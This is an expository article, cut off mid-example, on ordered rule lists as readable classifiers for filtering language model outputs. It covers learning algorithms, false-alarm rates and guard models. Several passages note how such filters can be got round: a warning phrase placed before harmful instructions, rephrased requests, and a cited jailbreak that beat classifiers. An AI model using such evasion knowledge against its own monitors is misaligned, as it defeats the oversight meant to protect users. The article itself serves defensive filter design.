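# Rule lists as classifiers for monitoring and filtering AI outputs

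## What a rule list is, and what filtering AI outputs asks of it

A rule list is a classifier made of if-then rules in a fixed order. To label an input, a program goes down the list, stops at the first rule whose "if" part is true, and gives the input the label in that rule's "then" part. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced the form as the "decision list", a name many papers still use, and proved that a program can learn such lists efficiently from labelled examples. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, fitted short rule lists to criminal records and police stops. They chose the form because "the rules provide a reason for each prediction".

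Companies that run language models screen what their models write for harmful content, mostly with neural networks whose workings nobody can read. A rule list could take over part of that screening only if a manageable number of readable rules can distinguish harmful from harmless content with very few mistakes.

### Four rules and three outputs

Suppose that a company runs a chatbot for household advice and passes everything the chatbot writes through this list:

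1. If the output contains a warning phrase from a fixed list ("never mix", "do not combine"), allow it.
2. If the output names two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas together, block it.
3. If the output gives a dose of a medicine, send it to a person.
4. Otherwise, allow it.

The "if" part of a rule is its condition (many papers call it the antecedent), and it is either true or false for each output. Rule 4 is the default rule. Its condition is always true, so every output gets a verdict.

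| Output | Conditions that are true | Rule that decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Never mix bleach with ammonia: the fumes are poisonous." | 1, 2, 4 | 1 | allow |
| "For a stubborn stain, add some ammonia to the bleach." | 2, 4 | 2 | block |
| "An adult can take 400 mg of ibuprofen." | 3, 4 | 3 | send to a person |

A rule captures an output if it is the first rule in the list that matches the output. In symbols, rule *k* captures *x* when condition *p<sub>k</sub>* is true of *x* and *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*k*−1</sub> are all false. The support of a condition, by contrast, is the share of the data for which the condition is true, regardless of earlier rules. The condition of rule 2 is true of two of the three outputs, so its support is two thirds, but rule 2 captures only one of them because rule 1 captures the other.

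Rivest described a decision list as a general pattern with exceptions, in which the exceptions come first. Rule 1 is such an exception. It allows warnings about dangerous mixtures, although the filter normally blocks text about them. If rules 1 and 2 are swapped, the warning about bleach matches the rule on dangerous pairs first, and the filter blocks safety advice. The other two verdicts stay the same. In general, swapping two neighbouring rules with different labels changes the verdict for exactly those outputs that match both conditions and no earlier one, and one can work this out by hand.

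Reading the list also reveals a flaw. Rule 1 allows an output that opens with "never mix these in a closed room" and then explains how to mix them outdoors. Fixed tests on wording are easy to satisfy by accident or on purpose, so some recent systems use a trained model to determine whether a condition is true.

### The same conditions as a rule set, a tree and a scorecard

Several other kinds of classifier look much like rule lists, and papers on AI safety often call them all "rule-based". They differ in what they do when more than one condition is true.

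Without their order, the first three rules form a rule set. The bleach warning matches one rule that allows it and another that blocks it, so the company needs another way to settle the conflict. Letting the strictest verdict win, for example, would block the warning. To keep the exception without the order, the company has to write it into the blocking rule ("names a dangerous pair and contains no warning phrase"). The dose rule needs two such additions, and the tenth rule of a long list could need nine.

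Rules cannot conflict when they all give the same label. Rivest showed that a set of such rules can be turned into a list by putting them in any order and adding a default rule with the opposite label. The best-known example from Angelino and colleagues has this form. It predicts that a defendant will reoffend within two years if the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no reoffending. Reordering the three rules can change which rule produces a prediction, but not the prediction itself.

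Where order matters, a reader has to know the earlier rules to understand a later one. Rule 3 of the household list covers only outputs that give a dose, name no dangerous pair and contain no warning phrase, though read alone it seems to cover any output that gives a dose. Segal and Etzioni (1994), in *Learning Decision Lists Using Homogeneous Rules*, made this point about learning algorithms, which may find rules one at a time although the rules "can only be evaluated in concert". People have the same problem, and it gets worse as a list gets longer.

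In a decision tree, the answer to each question determines what comes next. The household list is a lopsided tree, in which answering "yes" to "Is there a warning phrase?" leads straight to a verdict and only "no" leads to another question. In a general tree, "yes" could lead to more questions too. Any list can be written as a tree, and any tree as a list with one rule for each endpoint, whose condition combines all the answers leading there. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2023) notes that both forms assign each input to exactly one rule or branch, but the rules of a list may overlap because their order determines which one applies.

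*Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) calls rule lists "strictly more expressive" than decision trees of a given size. Size here means the depth of the tree and the number of tests in a single rule, so it doesn't limit how many rules the list has. A tree of depth 5 can have 32 leaves, and the matching list may need nearly as many rules, which matters more to someone who has to read the list than its greater expressiveness does.

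A scorecard adds a weight for each condition that holds and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose a dangerous pair scores 3 points, a dose 1 point and a warning phrase −3, and the filter blocks an output at 3 or more, sends it to a person at 1 or 2, and allows the rest. The three sample outputs get the same verdicts as before, but the methods disagree on an output that meets all three conditions: "If the fumes gave you a headache, take 400 mg of ibuprofen, and never mix bleach with ammonia again." The list and the equivalent tree allow it, the rule set in which the strictest verdict wins blocks it, and the scorecard gives it 1 point and sends it to a person. (With −4 for a warning phrase, the scorecard would agree with the list on all eight combinations of the three conditions.) Scoring may be the better way to judge text in which many weak signs add up, but its verdicts take longer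 to explain because they depend on the whole sum rather than a single rule.

### What a safety classifier does, and what "auditable" means

Developers train language models to avoid harmful answers, but the training sometimes fails. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes filtering as an additional layer applied when the model is used, in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the model's response before the user sees it. In Anthropic's own tests, such classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to under 5%, although one participant in a public challenge still found a prompt that got past the system on every question.

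An output filter can allow an answer, block it, or send it to a person. It can run before release, on the complete answer or on each sentence as the model produces it. The vision-language guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) checks each sentence and stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, typically 7% of the way through. A filter can also run later on stored conversations to alert staff, though it can no longer block anything by then.

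Many filters compute a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested one such monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. The score also helps to choose which cases people review. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) sent a reviewer the half of the items on which a model was least confident. For the best of six general-purpose models, the error rate on the remaining half fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. For the model that improved least, it fell only from about 32% to 25%. A plain rule list has no score, but it can include a rule like the third one above, or give a probability in place of each label, as in *Directional Decision Lists* (2015).

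The usual tool for monitoring and filtering AI outputs is a guard model, a neural network (often a language model) trained to label prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is typical. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes it as an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters that was trained further to output "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, to name the category of harm.

A category does not explain why an output was assigned to it. Newer guard models therefore produce explanations, and some of their developers call the result auditable. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one network to reach the verdict and a second, smaller one to write an explanation on request. A language model judged up to 87.73% of these explanations acceptable. The second network works from the internal states of the first, so its explanations can draw on evidence of how the verdict was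 reached. But it is trained to write text that resembles good explanations, and an acceptable explanation can still be wrong about how the first network reached its verdict.

For a rule list, the word can have a stricter meaning, with three parts. Each verdict comes with the name of the rule that produced it. A person can read the whole classifier, including rules that have never fired. And a person can check a change before deploying it, by running the old and new versions over stored outputs and looking at every verdict that differs. An operator can run the same comparison on a guard model, but it covers only the stored outputs. Reading a rule list also shows how a change would affect outputs that no model has written yet, as in the swap of rules 1 and 2. All three parts weaken when a trained model decides the conditions, because a person can then read the order of the rules but not the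 conditions themselves.

### Why rare harm makes the task hard

Here, flagging an output means either blocking it or sending it to a person. Three numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. Precision affects reviewers most directly, because the lower it is, the more of their time goes to false alarms.

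Recall and the false positive rate each concern one kind of output. Precision depends on the mixture. If *π* is the share of outputs that are harmful, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, then

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Take a million outputs of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter with 90% recall. It catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs. What happens next depends almost entirely on the other 999,000:

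| False positive rate | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | about 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | about 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | about 90% |

In the first row, a false positive rate of 1% means that eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. Raising recall to 100% would raise precision only to 9%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, where attacks are also rare.

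Published test results tend to hide this because researchers use test sets with many harmful examples, often half of the total. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial text-safety service on such sets, in a study commissioned and paid for by an outside firm. On the English cases, the service's precision was 96% to 100%, depending on the type of harm. He calculated that if only 1% of messages were harmful, one could count on a precision of only 8% to 20%. These figures are deliberately cautious because they use the worst values his data could not rule out. For three types of harm, he saw no false alarms, but with little more than a hundred harmless messages of each type, the true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 3.2%. By the same method, showing that a filter's false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,800 harmless examples with no false alarms.

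Current guard models are some way from that mark on test sets. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports false positive rates of 3.5% and 4.3% for its two model sizes, with miss rates just under 10%. If 1 output in 1,000 were harmful, those rates would give a precision between 2% and 3%. The paper's own recheck of the labels found that most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the test set, while 97% of the false alarms were real errors. False positive rates are higher on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In *Exstill* (2026), three public guard models flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of a set of such prompts, and the paper's own guard flagged 9.8%.

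Ordinary traffic contains fewer such traps, so these rates probably overstate the problem in daily use. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran their small Polish guard model on real user prompts and measured a false positive rate of 0.63% and a precision of 77.65%, compared with 4.70% and 31.55% for a competing model. But *Baszta* (2026) points out that a few percent of those prompts were harmful. If only 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful and the model caught 90% of them, the same false positive rate would mean that only about one flag in eight was correct.

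Raising the threshold for flagging an output reduces false alarms but lets more harm through, and the right balance depends on how bad each error is. Hu found that when harmful items made up 5% or less and both errors counted the same, the general-purpose model with the lowest error rate missed 54% of the harmful items. If only 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful and both errors still count the same, using no filter produces the fewest errors. The filter in the first row of the table raises about eleven false alarms for each harmful output it catches, so it is worth using only if a miss is more than eleven times as bad as a false alarm. That is plainly true of instructions for building a weapon, but it may not be true of rude language.

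Exactly one rule in a rule list captures each output, so the list's false positive rate is the sum of what its flagging rules contribute. A company that can tolerate a rate of 0.1% can therefore see how much each rule adds to the total. In the household list, rule 3 would reach that limit by itself if it captured one harmless answer in a thousand.

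## Learning a list one rule at a time, 1987 to 1996

A company can write a rule list by hand, or it can have people label a few thousand outputs and let a program learn the list from them. The basic method of the learning programs published between 1987 and 1996 is to find a good rule, set aside the examples it captures, and look for the next rule among the rest. Rivest proved that this works when a perfect list exists and nobody has mislabelled an example. Later researchers worked mostly on data with mistakes in it.

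### What lists with short conditions can express

Rivest describes each input by *n* attributes that are either true or false, such as "contains a warning phrase". A test requires one attribute to be true, or requires it to be false. A condition joins tests with "and", and the default rule's condition has no tests. Rivest's lists have two labels, and *k*-DL is his name for everything such lists can express with at most *k* tests per condition.

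This class contains several older ones. A *k*-DNF formula joins conditions of at most *k* tests with "or". For example, an output is harmful if A and B hold, or if C holds and D does not. All the conditions lead to the same label, so adding a default rule turns the formula into a list. A *k*-CNF formula swaps "and" and "or". Its negation is a *k*-DNF formula, so one can write the list for the negation and then swap the two labels in every rule. A decision tree of depth *k* is equivalent to a *k*-DNF formula with one condition for each endpoint labelled "harmful".

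Lists can also express things that these forms cannot. For example, a list with a single test in each condition can allow outputs with a warning phrase, then block those that name a dangerous pair, then block those that give a dose, and allow everything else. DNF needs conditions with two tests to express the same rule, such as "dangerous pair and no warning phrase". A CNF formula with one test in each group cannot express "a dangerous pair or a dose". Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found a false step in Rivest's proof that lists go beyond both forms, and replaced it with a stronger theorem that lists with at most two tests per condition can express functions for which DNF and CNF both need groups containing all *n* attributes.

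### Rivest's greedy algorithm

Suppose that people have labelled five outputs of the household chatbot as harmful or harmless:

| | Output | Warning phrase | Dangerous pair | Dose | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Never mix bleach with ammonia." | yes | yes | no | harmless |
| 2 | "Add some ammonia to the bleach." | no | yes | no | harmful |
| 3 | "An adult can take 400 mg of ibuprofen." | no | no | yes | harmless |
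| 4 | "Rinse the cloth in cold water." | no | no | no | harmless |
| 5 | "Do not combine whites and colours." | yes | no | no | harmless |

With at most one test per condition, there are seven possible conditions: one that is always true, and two for each of the three attributes (true or false). The algorithm goes through them until it finds a condition whose matching examples all have the same label. It makes this condition and label the next rule, removes the matching examples, and starts again with the rest. It stops when no examples are left. If no condition qualifies, it reports that no list in *k*-DL fits the data.

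Here the condition that is always true fails at first because the five examples do not all have the same label. "Warning phrase" matches examples 1 and 5, both harmless, so rule 1 allows outputs with a warning phrase. Examples 2, 3 and 4 remain. "Dangerous pair" now matches only example 2, so rule 2 blocks outputs that name a dangerous pair. This condition did not qualify at the start because it also matched a harmless warning, before rule 1 removed that example. Examples 3 and 4 are both harmless, so the condition that is always true now qualifies, and the last rule allows everything else.

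If the program had tried the conditions in another order, with "dose" early, it would have begun with a rule allowing any output that gives a dose, because "dose" matches only example 3, which is harmless. That rule reflects a coincidence in a small sample. The program could still have added the same three rules as before, and the resulting list of four rules would have fit all five examples.

Such a choice can never lead to a dead end if some list *L* fits all the examples. *L* then also fits whatever examples remain after the program has removed some. The first rule of *L* that matches any remaining example gives the label for every remaining example it matches, because no earlier rule matches any of them. Since *L* fits these examples, they must all have that rule's label. The program can therefore use the rule's condition for its next rule, whatever it chose before.

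The two lists differ on new outputs. If the chatbot recommends 400 mg of ibuprofen and then tells the user to add ammonia to the bleach, the three-rule list blocks the answer and the four-rule list allows it. The five examples are not enough to tell which list is right. Rivest suggested choosing the condition that explains the most examples, to try to get a shorter list. For this table, the list would start with "no dangerous pair", which matches examples 3, 4 and 5. But finding the shortest list that fits a sample is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large sample.

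A learned list may be too long for a person to read. Rivest's guarantee limits the length of each condition, but the list can have as many rules as there are possible conditions. With 20 attributes and up to two tests per condition, it can have as many as 821 rules. If conditions can be any length, finding a list that fits the data is trivial, because a program can turn each example into its own rule. Rivest called such lists uninteresting because they are as long as the data.

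He also remarked that the proof works for any conditions, as long as there are a manageable number of them and the program can evaluate each one quickly. It therefore applies to much newer systems, where a condition could be a trained model's answer, provided the model always gives the same answer for the same input.

### How many examples are enough

A list that fits the training examples may still be wrong about new ones. Rivest used a result by Blumer and colleagues to bound this risk. Suppose that a list gives the wrong label to more than a share *ε* of all inputs. The chance that it nevertheless fits *m* randomly drawn examples is less than (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>. If there are |*F*| possible lists, the chance that any list this bad fits all the examples is at most |*F*|(1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>. To push this chance below *δ*, it is enough to have

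*m* ≥ (1/*ε*)(ln |*F*| + ln(1/*δ*)).

The number of possible lists depends on the number of possible conditions, *N*. A list can omit each condition or assign it either of two labels, which makes 3<sup>*N*</sup> combinations, and the rules can come in at most *N*! orders. With 20 attributes there are 40 tests, so there are 41 conditions with at most one test, including the condition with no test. For lists that use only these conditions, ln |*F*| is at most 41 ln 3 + ln(41!), or about 159. With *ε* = *δ* = 0.05, the formula gives 20 × (159 + 3), or about 3,200 examples. Allowing pairs of tests would add another 780 conditions.

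| Tests per condition | Possible conditions | Examples for 5% error | Examples for 0.01% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | about 3,200 | about 1.6 million |
| 2 | 821 | about 112,000 | about 56 million |
| 3 | 10,701 | about 2 million | about 1 billion |

The last column is closer to what an output filter needs. If 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, a list that allows everything has an error of only 0.1%, so a guarantee of at most 5% error is useless. With an error of at most 0.01%, the filter misses no more than a tenth of the harmful outputs, but guaranteeing this takes 500 times as many examples as guaranteeing 5%.

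These numbers are upper limits, and far fewer examples may be enough in practice. They allow for the worst possible distribution of inputs, and they separately count many lists that always give the same verdicts as each other. The guarantee also has conditions that a filter will rarely meet. The examples have to come from the same source as the outputs that the filter will later see, so a company can't collect extra harmful examples to make them more common in the training set. If users learn to phrase their requests so that harmful answers pass the filter, the source has changed and the guarantee no longer applies.

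The most serious limitation is that every label has to be right. If two outputs have the same attributes and people label one harmful and the other harmless, no list can fit both, and the algorithm fails. If a wrong label doesn't cause a contradiction, the algorithm may add a rule just to fit it. Rivest left open whether a program can learn lists efficiently when a small share of the labels are wrong. He also asked about learning from examples of only one label and from examples with unknown attributes.

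### CN2 accepts rules that are sometimes wrong

Clark and Niblett (1989), in *The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, dropped the requirement that a rule fit every example. Like Rivest's algorithm, CN2 learns a rule list by repeatedly finding a rule and removing the examples it captures. Each rule gets the most common label among the examples it captures, even if some have another label. When CN2 finds no further condition that is good enough, it adds a default rule with the most common label in the training data.

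CN2 also avoids trying every condition, by using a beam search. If a collection of texts contains 10,000 different words and each word is an attribute, there are about 200 million conditions with two tests. The search starts with the condition that has no tests, adds every possible test to it, and keeps the best few results. It then adds every possible test to each of these, again keeps only the best, and continues until none is left to extend. Clark and Niblett kept 15 conditions at each step in their experiments. Keeping more makes the search slower but reduces the risk of discarding a condition that would have become good after one more test.

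To compare conditions, CN2 computes the entropy of the labels among the examples that a condition matches:

entropy = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*,

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the matching examples that have label *i*. A condition that matches only harmful examples has an entropy of 0, the best possible value. An even mixture of two labels gives 1, and a mixture of 80 harmful and 20 harmless examples gives about 0.72.

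Low entropy can be due to chance, especially when a condition matches few examples. CN2 therefore compares the number of matched examples with each label to the number expected if the same number of examples were drawn at random. If *f<sub>i</sub>* is the observed number for label *i* and *e<sub>i</sub>* is the expected number, CN2 computes 2 Σ *f<sub>i</sub>* ln(*f<sub>i</sub>*/*e<sub>i</sub>*). With two labels, a value above 6.63 should occur by chance only 1% of the time. If half of all examples are harmful, a condition that matches only five examples, all harmful, scores 2 × 5 × ln 2 = 6.93 and just passes.

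This test is much weaker when harm is rare. If 1 example in 1,000 is harmful, a condition that matches a single harmful example and nothing else scores 2 × ln 1,000 = 13.8 and passes easily. Any one condition is unlikely to do this by luck, but a program that tries thousands of conditions will find many that do.

In an experiment with artificial data, Clark and Niblett saw the effect of trying many conditions. They replaced all the values in 100 training examples with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn. With twelve two-valued attributes, CN2 still produced a list with more than two dozen attribute tests and an accuracy of 45%. When each attribute had eight values, conditions matched too few examples to pass the significance test, and CN2 correctly returned only the default rule.

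On real data, the test did keep lists short. Among 148 patients with suspected cancer of the lymph system, CN2 reached 82% accuracy with an average of eight rules, each with fewer than two tests. A program that fitted every training example used about six times as many tests and reached 76%. A simple Bayesian classifier, which combines evidence from all the attributes, did about as well as CN2, with 83%. The other two datasets were harder. For the recurrence of breast cancer, CN2's list was no better than always predicting the most common outcome. For the location of a primary tumour, it was right in 36% of cases, compared with 42% for a pruned decision tree.

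The artificial data also showed that a rule list's errors tend to come from its default rule. With 10% of the values randomised, the rules that CN2 had found were right 95% of the time, but the whole list was right only 82% of the time because the default rule was little better than chance. That is fine for someone who wants to learn from the individual rules, but it is more worrying in an output filter whose default rule is "allow", because the harmful outputs that the filter misses fall under that rule.

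In *Rule Induction with CN2*, Clark and Boswell later replaced entropy with an estimate of each rule's accuracy. They pointed out that entropy prefers a condition that matches five examples of one label to a condition that matches 1,000 examples of that label and one exception, although the second is much more reliable. Their estimate is (*c* + 1)/(*t* + *k*), where *t* is the number of examples the rule captures, *c* is the number of those with the rule's label, and *k* here is the number of labels. With two labels, the estimate is 99.8% for the rule with 1,000 examples and one exception, 85.7% for the rule with five examples, and about 67% for a rule that captures a single example. On twelve datasets, the change raised CN2's accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points and shortened the lists. The formula assumes that all labels are equally common, so it still overestimates the accuracy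 of a rule that captures one example of rare harm.

They also made a version of CN2 that learns a rule set. It goes through the labels one at a time and, after finding a rule, removes only the captured examples that have the rule's label. The other examples stay, so each rule has to be right without relying on earlier rules to remove the exceptions. If a new input matches rules with different labels, the program adds up the training examples those rules captured and picks the most common label. In one example, a large, beaked, two-legged animal that doesn't fly matches two rules for "bird" and one for "elephant". Together the rules captured 35 birds and 10 elephants in training, so the label is "bird".

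These rule sets were about 2 percentage points more accurate than the lists, perhaps because a bad rule causes fewer errors when others can outvote it. But they were also about twice as large. A reader can understand each rule without the ones before it, but explaining a disputed verdict requires looking at all the rules that matched and their counts.

### RIPPER grows, prunes and revises

*Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995) presented RIPPER, still one of the best-known rule learners. Weka, a free collection of machine-learning programs, includes a version called JRip. RIPPER learns rules for one label at a time. With two labels, it produces a rule list in which every rule before the default gives the same label and the default gives the other, so the order of the rules before the default doesn't affect the result.

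Suppose RIPPER is learning rules that block harmful outputs. It randomly puts two thirds of the examples into a growing set and the rest into a pruning set. It then grows a rule by adding one test at a time, each time choosing the test with the highest FOIL gain, until the rule matches no harmless example in the growing set. The measure is named after FOIL, a program from *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (Quinlan, 1990) that learns logical rules about relations, such as which points in a network can reach each other.

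The measure starts from the information in learning that an example is harmful. If the rule matches *p*<sub>0</sub> harmful and *n*<sub>0</sub> harmless examples, this is −log<sub>2</sub>(*p*<sub>0</sub>/(*p*<sub>0</sub> + *n*<sub>0</sub>)) bits. The rarer the harmful examples are in the mixture, the larger the number. A good test makes them more common and so reduces it. For yes-or-no attributes, the gain is this reduction multiplied by the number of harmful examples that the rule still matches:

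gain = *p*<sub>1</sub> × [log<sub>2</sub>(*p*<sub>1</sub>/(*p*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>1</sub>)) − log<sub>2</sub>(*p*<sub>0</sub>/(*p*<sub>0</sub> + *n*<sub>0</sub>))].

Take a rule that so far matches 100 harmful and 900 harmless examples, and a test that leaves 80 harmful and 20 harmless ones. The harmful share rises from 10% to 80%. That is a factor of eight, or exactly 3 bits, and 80 × 3 = 240. Here is how that test compares with two others:

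| Test | Harmful examples left | Harmless examples left | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 240 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 66 |
| C | 95 | 600 | 43 |

Test B removes all the harmless examples but also removes most of the harmful ones. Test C keeps nearly all the harmful examples but removes only a third of the harmless ones. RIPPER picks test A, then looks for another test to remove the remaining 20 harmless examples. The 20 harmful examples that test A loses go back into the pool, where later rules can capture them.

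A rule grown this way often includes tests that fit chance patterns in the growing set. RIPPER therefore tries deleting tests from the end of the rule and compares the versions on the pruning set. It keeps the version with the highest (*p* − *n*)/(*p* + *n*), where *p* and *n* are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples that the version matches. This is equivalent to choosing the version with the highest precision.

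RIPPER's predecessor, a fast program called IREP, chose rules by a measure equivalent to *p* − *n*. Cohen criticized this measure for ranking a rule that matches 2,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples above one that matches 1,000 positive examples and one negative, because *p* − *n* is 1,000 for the first rule and 999 for the second. On one simple artificial problem with no wrong labels, IREP's error stayed at 9.5% whether it had 100 examples or 100,000. Rivest's guarantee doesn't apply to IREP, because the list it returns might not fit the training data.

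IREP stopped adding rules as soon as a new rule was wrong more than half the time on the pruning set. A rule for a rare kind of case matches few examples there, so chance could end the search too early. RIPPER instead calculates how many bits it would take to write down the rules and then list the training examples they get wrong. A useful rule takes some bits to write down but saves more by shortening the list of errors. RIPPER stops adding rules when the total is more than 64 bits above the lowest total so far, or when no harmful examples are left. It then deletes rules whose removal reduces the total.

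Finally, for each finished rule, it grows a replacement from an empty rule and a revision from the existing one, this time pruning both to reduce the error of all the rules together. It keeps whichever of the three versions gives the lowest total number of bits. It then adds rules for any harmful examples that remain, and it can repeat the whole process. These revisions partly make up for choosing rules greedily, one at a time, but only a search over whole lists, which researchers took up later, can prove that no better list exists.

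Cohen compared RIPPER with C4.5rules, an established program that extracts rules from decision trees. Across 37 benchmark problems, RIPPER with two rounds of revision had a lower error rate on 21, a higher rate on 15, and the same rate on one. The difference was not statistically significant. IREP had a lower error rate than C4.5rules on only 11 problems and a higher rate on 23.

The difference in speed was much greater. On an artificial problem with 500,000 examples and 20% noise, RIPPER took 61 minutes of computing time. Cohen estimated that C4.5rules would have taken 79 years, extrapolating from smaller samples on which its running time grew with the cube of the number of examples. C4.5rules is slower because noisy data produces a huge decision tree, which it then has to cut down step by step, while RIPPER starts with a few rules and improves them.

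RIPPER's rules are easy to read, but the process that produces them is harder to check. *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner* (1999), which introduces a successor that combines many weighted rules, calls the best rule learners of the time "complex, hard to implement, and not well-understood formally". Weka's programmers reported two apparent bugs in the original RIPPER program that slightly affected the size and accuracy of its rules. An auditor can still examine the finished list without trusting the program that produced it.

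### Why "allow" becomes the default

In Cohen's experiments, RIPPER ordered the labels from rarest to most common. It wrote rules for the rarest label, removed the examples those rules covered, and moved on to the next label. The most common label got no rules and became the default. Harmful outputs are rare in ordinary traffic, so an output filter trained this way on that traffic has rules only for harm and allows everything else.

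This makes the list easier to read, because each rule is enough on its own to block an output. Adding a blocking rule can only increase the number of blocked outputs, and deleting one can only reduce it. But an exception, such as the one for warnings in the household list, can no longer have its own rule, so RIPPER has to write it into each blocking rule that needs it.

It also means that the filter allows any kind of harm that was absent from the training data. RIPPER's treatment of missing values adds to this risk. Every test on an attribute fails if the attribute's value is unknown, even a test that requires the attribute to be false. If a company's detector for dangerous pairs crashes, no rule that uses it can fire, and the output passes unless another rule catches it. Cohen chose this treatment so that the rules would rely on tests that are known to succeed. The operator of a safety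 filter would probably want an earlier rule that sends outputs with missing values to a person.

With three labels (allow, review and block), RIPPER orders the rules by how common each label is in the training data, rarest first, regardless of which error would be worse. If fewer outputs need review than need blocking, the review rules come before the blocking rules, and an output that matches both kinds goes to a person instead of being blocked.

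The make-up of the training set can reverse the default. A company might train on a nearly even mixture, like that of many test sets. If slightly more than half of the examples are harmful, RIPPER in its original form writes rules for harmless outputs and blocks everything else. If the two labels are equally common, the default depends on chance or the implementation, because RIPPER doesn't define an order for tied labels, according to Weka's documentation. Anyone who uses RIPPER for filtering should set the default by hand.

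### Learned rules for sorting e-mail

Until the late 1980s, people mostly sorted texts by subject using rules that experts wrote. In a survey of the field, Sebastiani (2001) describes how programs that learn from labelled texts became the main approach during the 1990s. Many of these programs gave every word a weight. In *Learning Rules that Classify E-Mail*, Cohen (1996) asked whether a program could instead learn short rules that ordinary users could read and change.

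His rules check whether certain words appear in certain parts of a message. One set recognises calls for papers, which are announcements inviting researchers to submit their work. It has three rules, which put a message in the category if its subject line contains "cfp" and "95", if its subject line contains "cfp" and "1995", or if its body contains "call" and "papers". In the first rule, "95" counts only when "cfp" also appears, whereas in a scorecard each word would add its weight regardless of the others. *Context-Sensitive Learning Methods for Text Categorization* (1999), which tested RIPPER on larger collections of text, treats this use of context as a defining feature of the method.

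Cohen expected these rules to go out of date. When the year changed, a user would have to replace "95" with "96", which takes a few seconds in a readable rule. He suspected that learning alone would not be enough for e-mail, since both the messages and the user's interests change, and that a good system would mix learned and hand-written rules.

For the experiments he changed RIPPER to handle every word in the sender, recipient and subject lines and the first 100 words of the body, without choosing a vocabulary beforehand. He also let the user set how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and RIPPER uses this ratio when it prunes and revises its rules. With such a setting, a company could treat letting through instructions for a weapon as far worse than blocking a harmless answer. The main comparisons, however, counted both errors equally.

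Cohen compared RIPPER with a common method that weights words by how often they appear in a message and how rare they are elsewhere, and then measures how close a message is to the typical message of a category. He trained both on samples of different sizes and counted how often one was significantly better on the remaining messages:

| Task | RIPPER better | RIPPER worse | No significant difference |
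|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising announcements of talks | 70 | 3 | 102 |
| 38 folders from a stay at Sydney University | 68 | 52 | 2,893 |
| 11 folders of a journal editor | 161 | 184 | 547 |
| 21 folders of a conference chair | 146 | 355 | 993 |
| 11 mailboxes of three other users | 132 | 21 | 331 |

RIPPER did best where a few distinctive words identify a category, as with announcements of talks, which usually contain words such as "talk", "abstract" and "speaker". Word weights did better on the conference chair's folders, most of which were organized by subject rather than sender, but even there the two methods gave the same answer for nearly 98% of the messages. Readable rules were therefore not much less accurate than word weights on these tasks. However, none of the senders was trying to get a message into the wrong folder, whereas a filter for harmful text has to deal with people who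 avoid the telltale words.

The 11 mailboxes came from users of Ishmail, a mail program built around a rule list. Each user had an ordered list of mailboxes with hand-written rules. A message went into the first mailbox whose rule accepted it, and the last mailbox accepted everything else. Some users couldn't write a good rule for certain categories, so they moved those messages by hand. Cohen realised that they had been labelling training data without knowing it. Reviewers who correct an output filter's verdicts produce labelled examples in the same way, and a program could use those examples to propose new rules.

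One of these mailboxes shows how little a low error rate can mean when a category is rare. A user had put 12 messages into a mailbox called "todo", and Cohen used 1,763 others as counterexamples. RIPPER had an error rate of 0.73%, and the weighted method had one of 0.67%. A filter that put nothing into the mailbox would have been wrong about 12 of the 1,775 messages, or 0.68%.

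## Searching over whole lists, 2015 to 2024

CN2 and RIPPER add one rule at a time, and each rule has to look useful when it is added, so they can miss rules that become useful only once other rules follow them. Since 2015, researchers have therefore written programs that compare whole lists. Some sample many promising lists. CORELS, by Angelino and colleagues, keeps searching until it has proved that no better list exists.

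### How a greedy program misses the best list

Take 1,000 outputs of the household chatbot, 100 of them harmful, and a program that can use three conditions:

| Condition | Harmful outputs matched | Harmless outputs matched |
|---|---|---|
| Warning phrase | 0 | 100 |
| Dangerous pair | 80 | 60 |
| Dangerous pair and the word "add" | 55 | 5 |

All 60 harmless outputs that name a dangerous pair contain a warning phrase.

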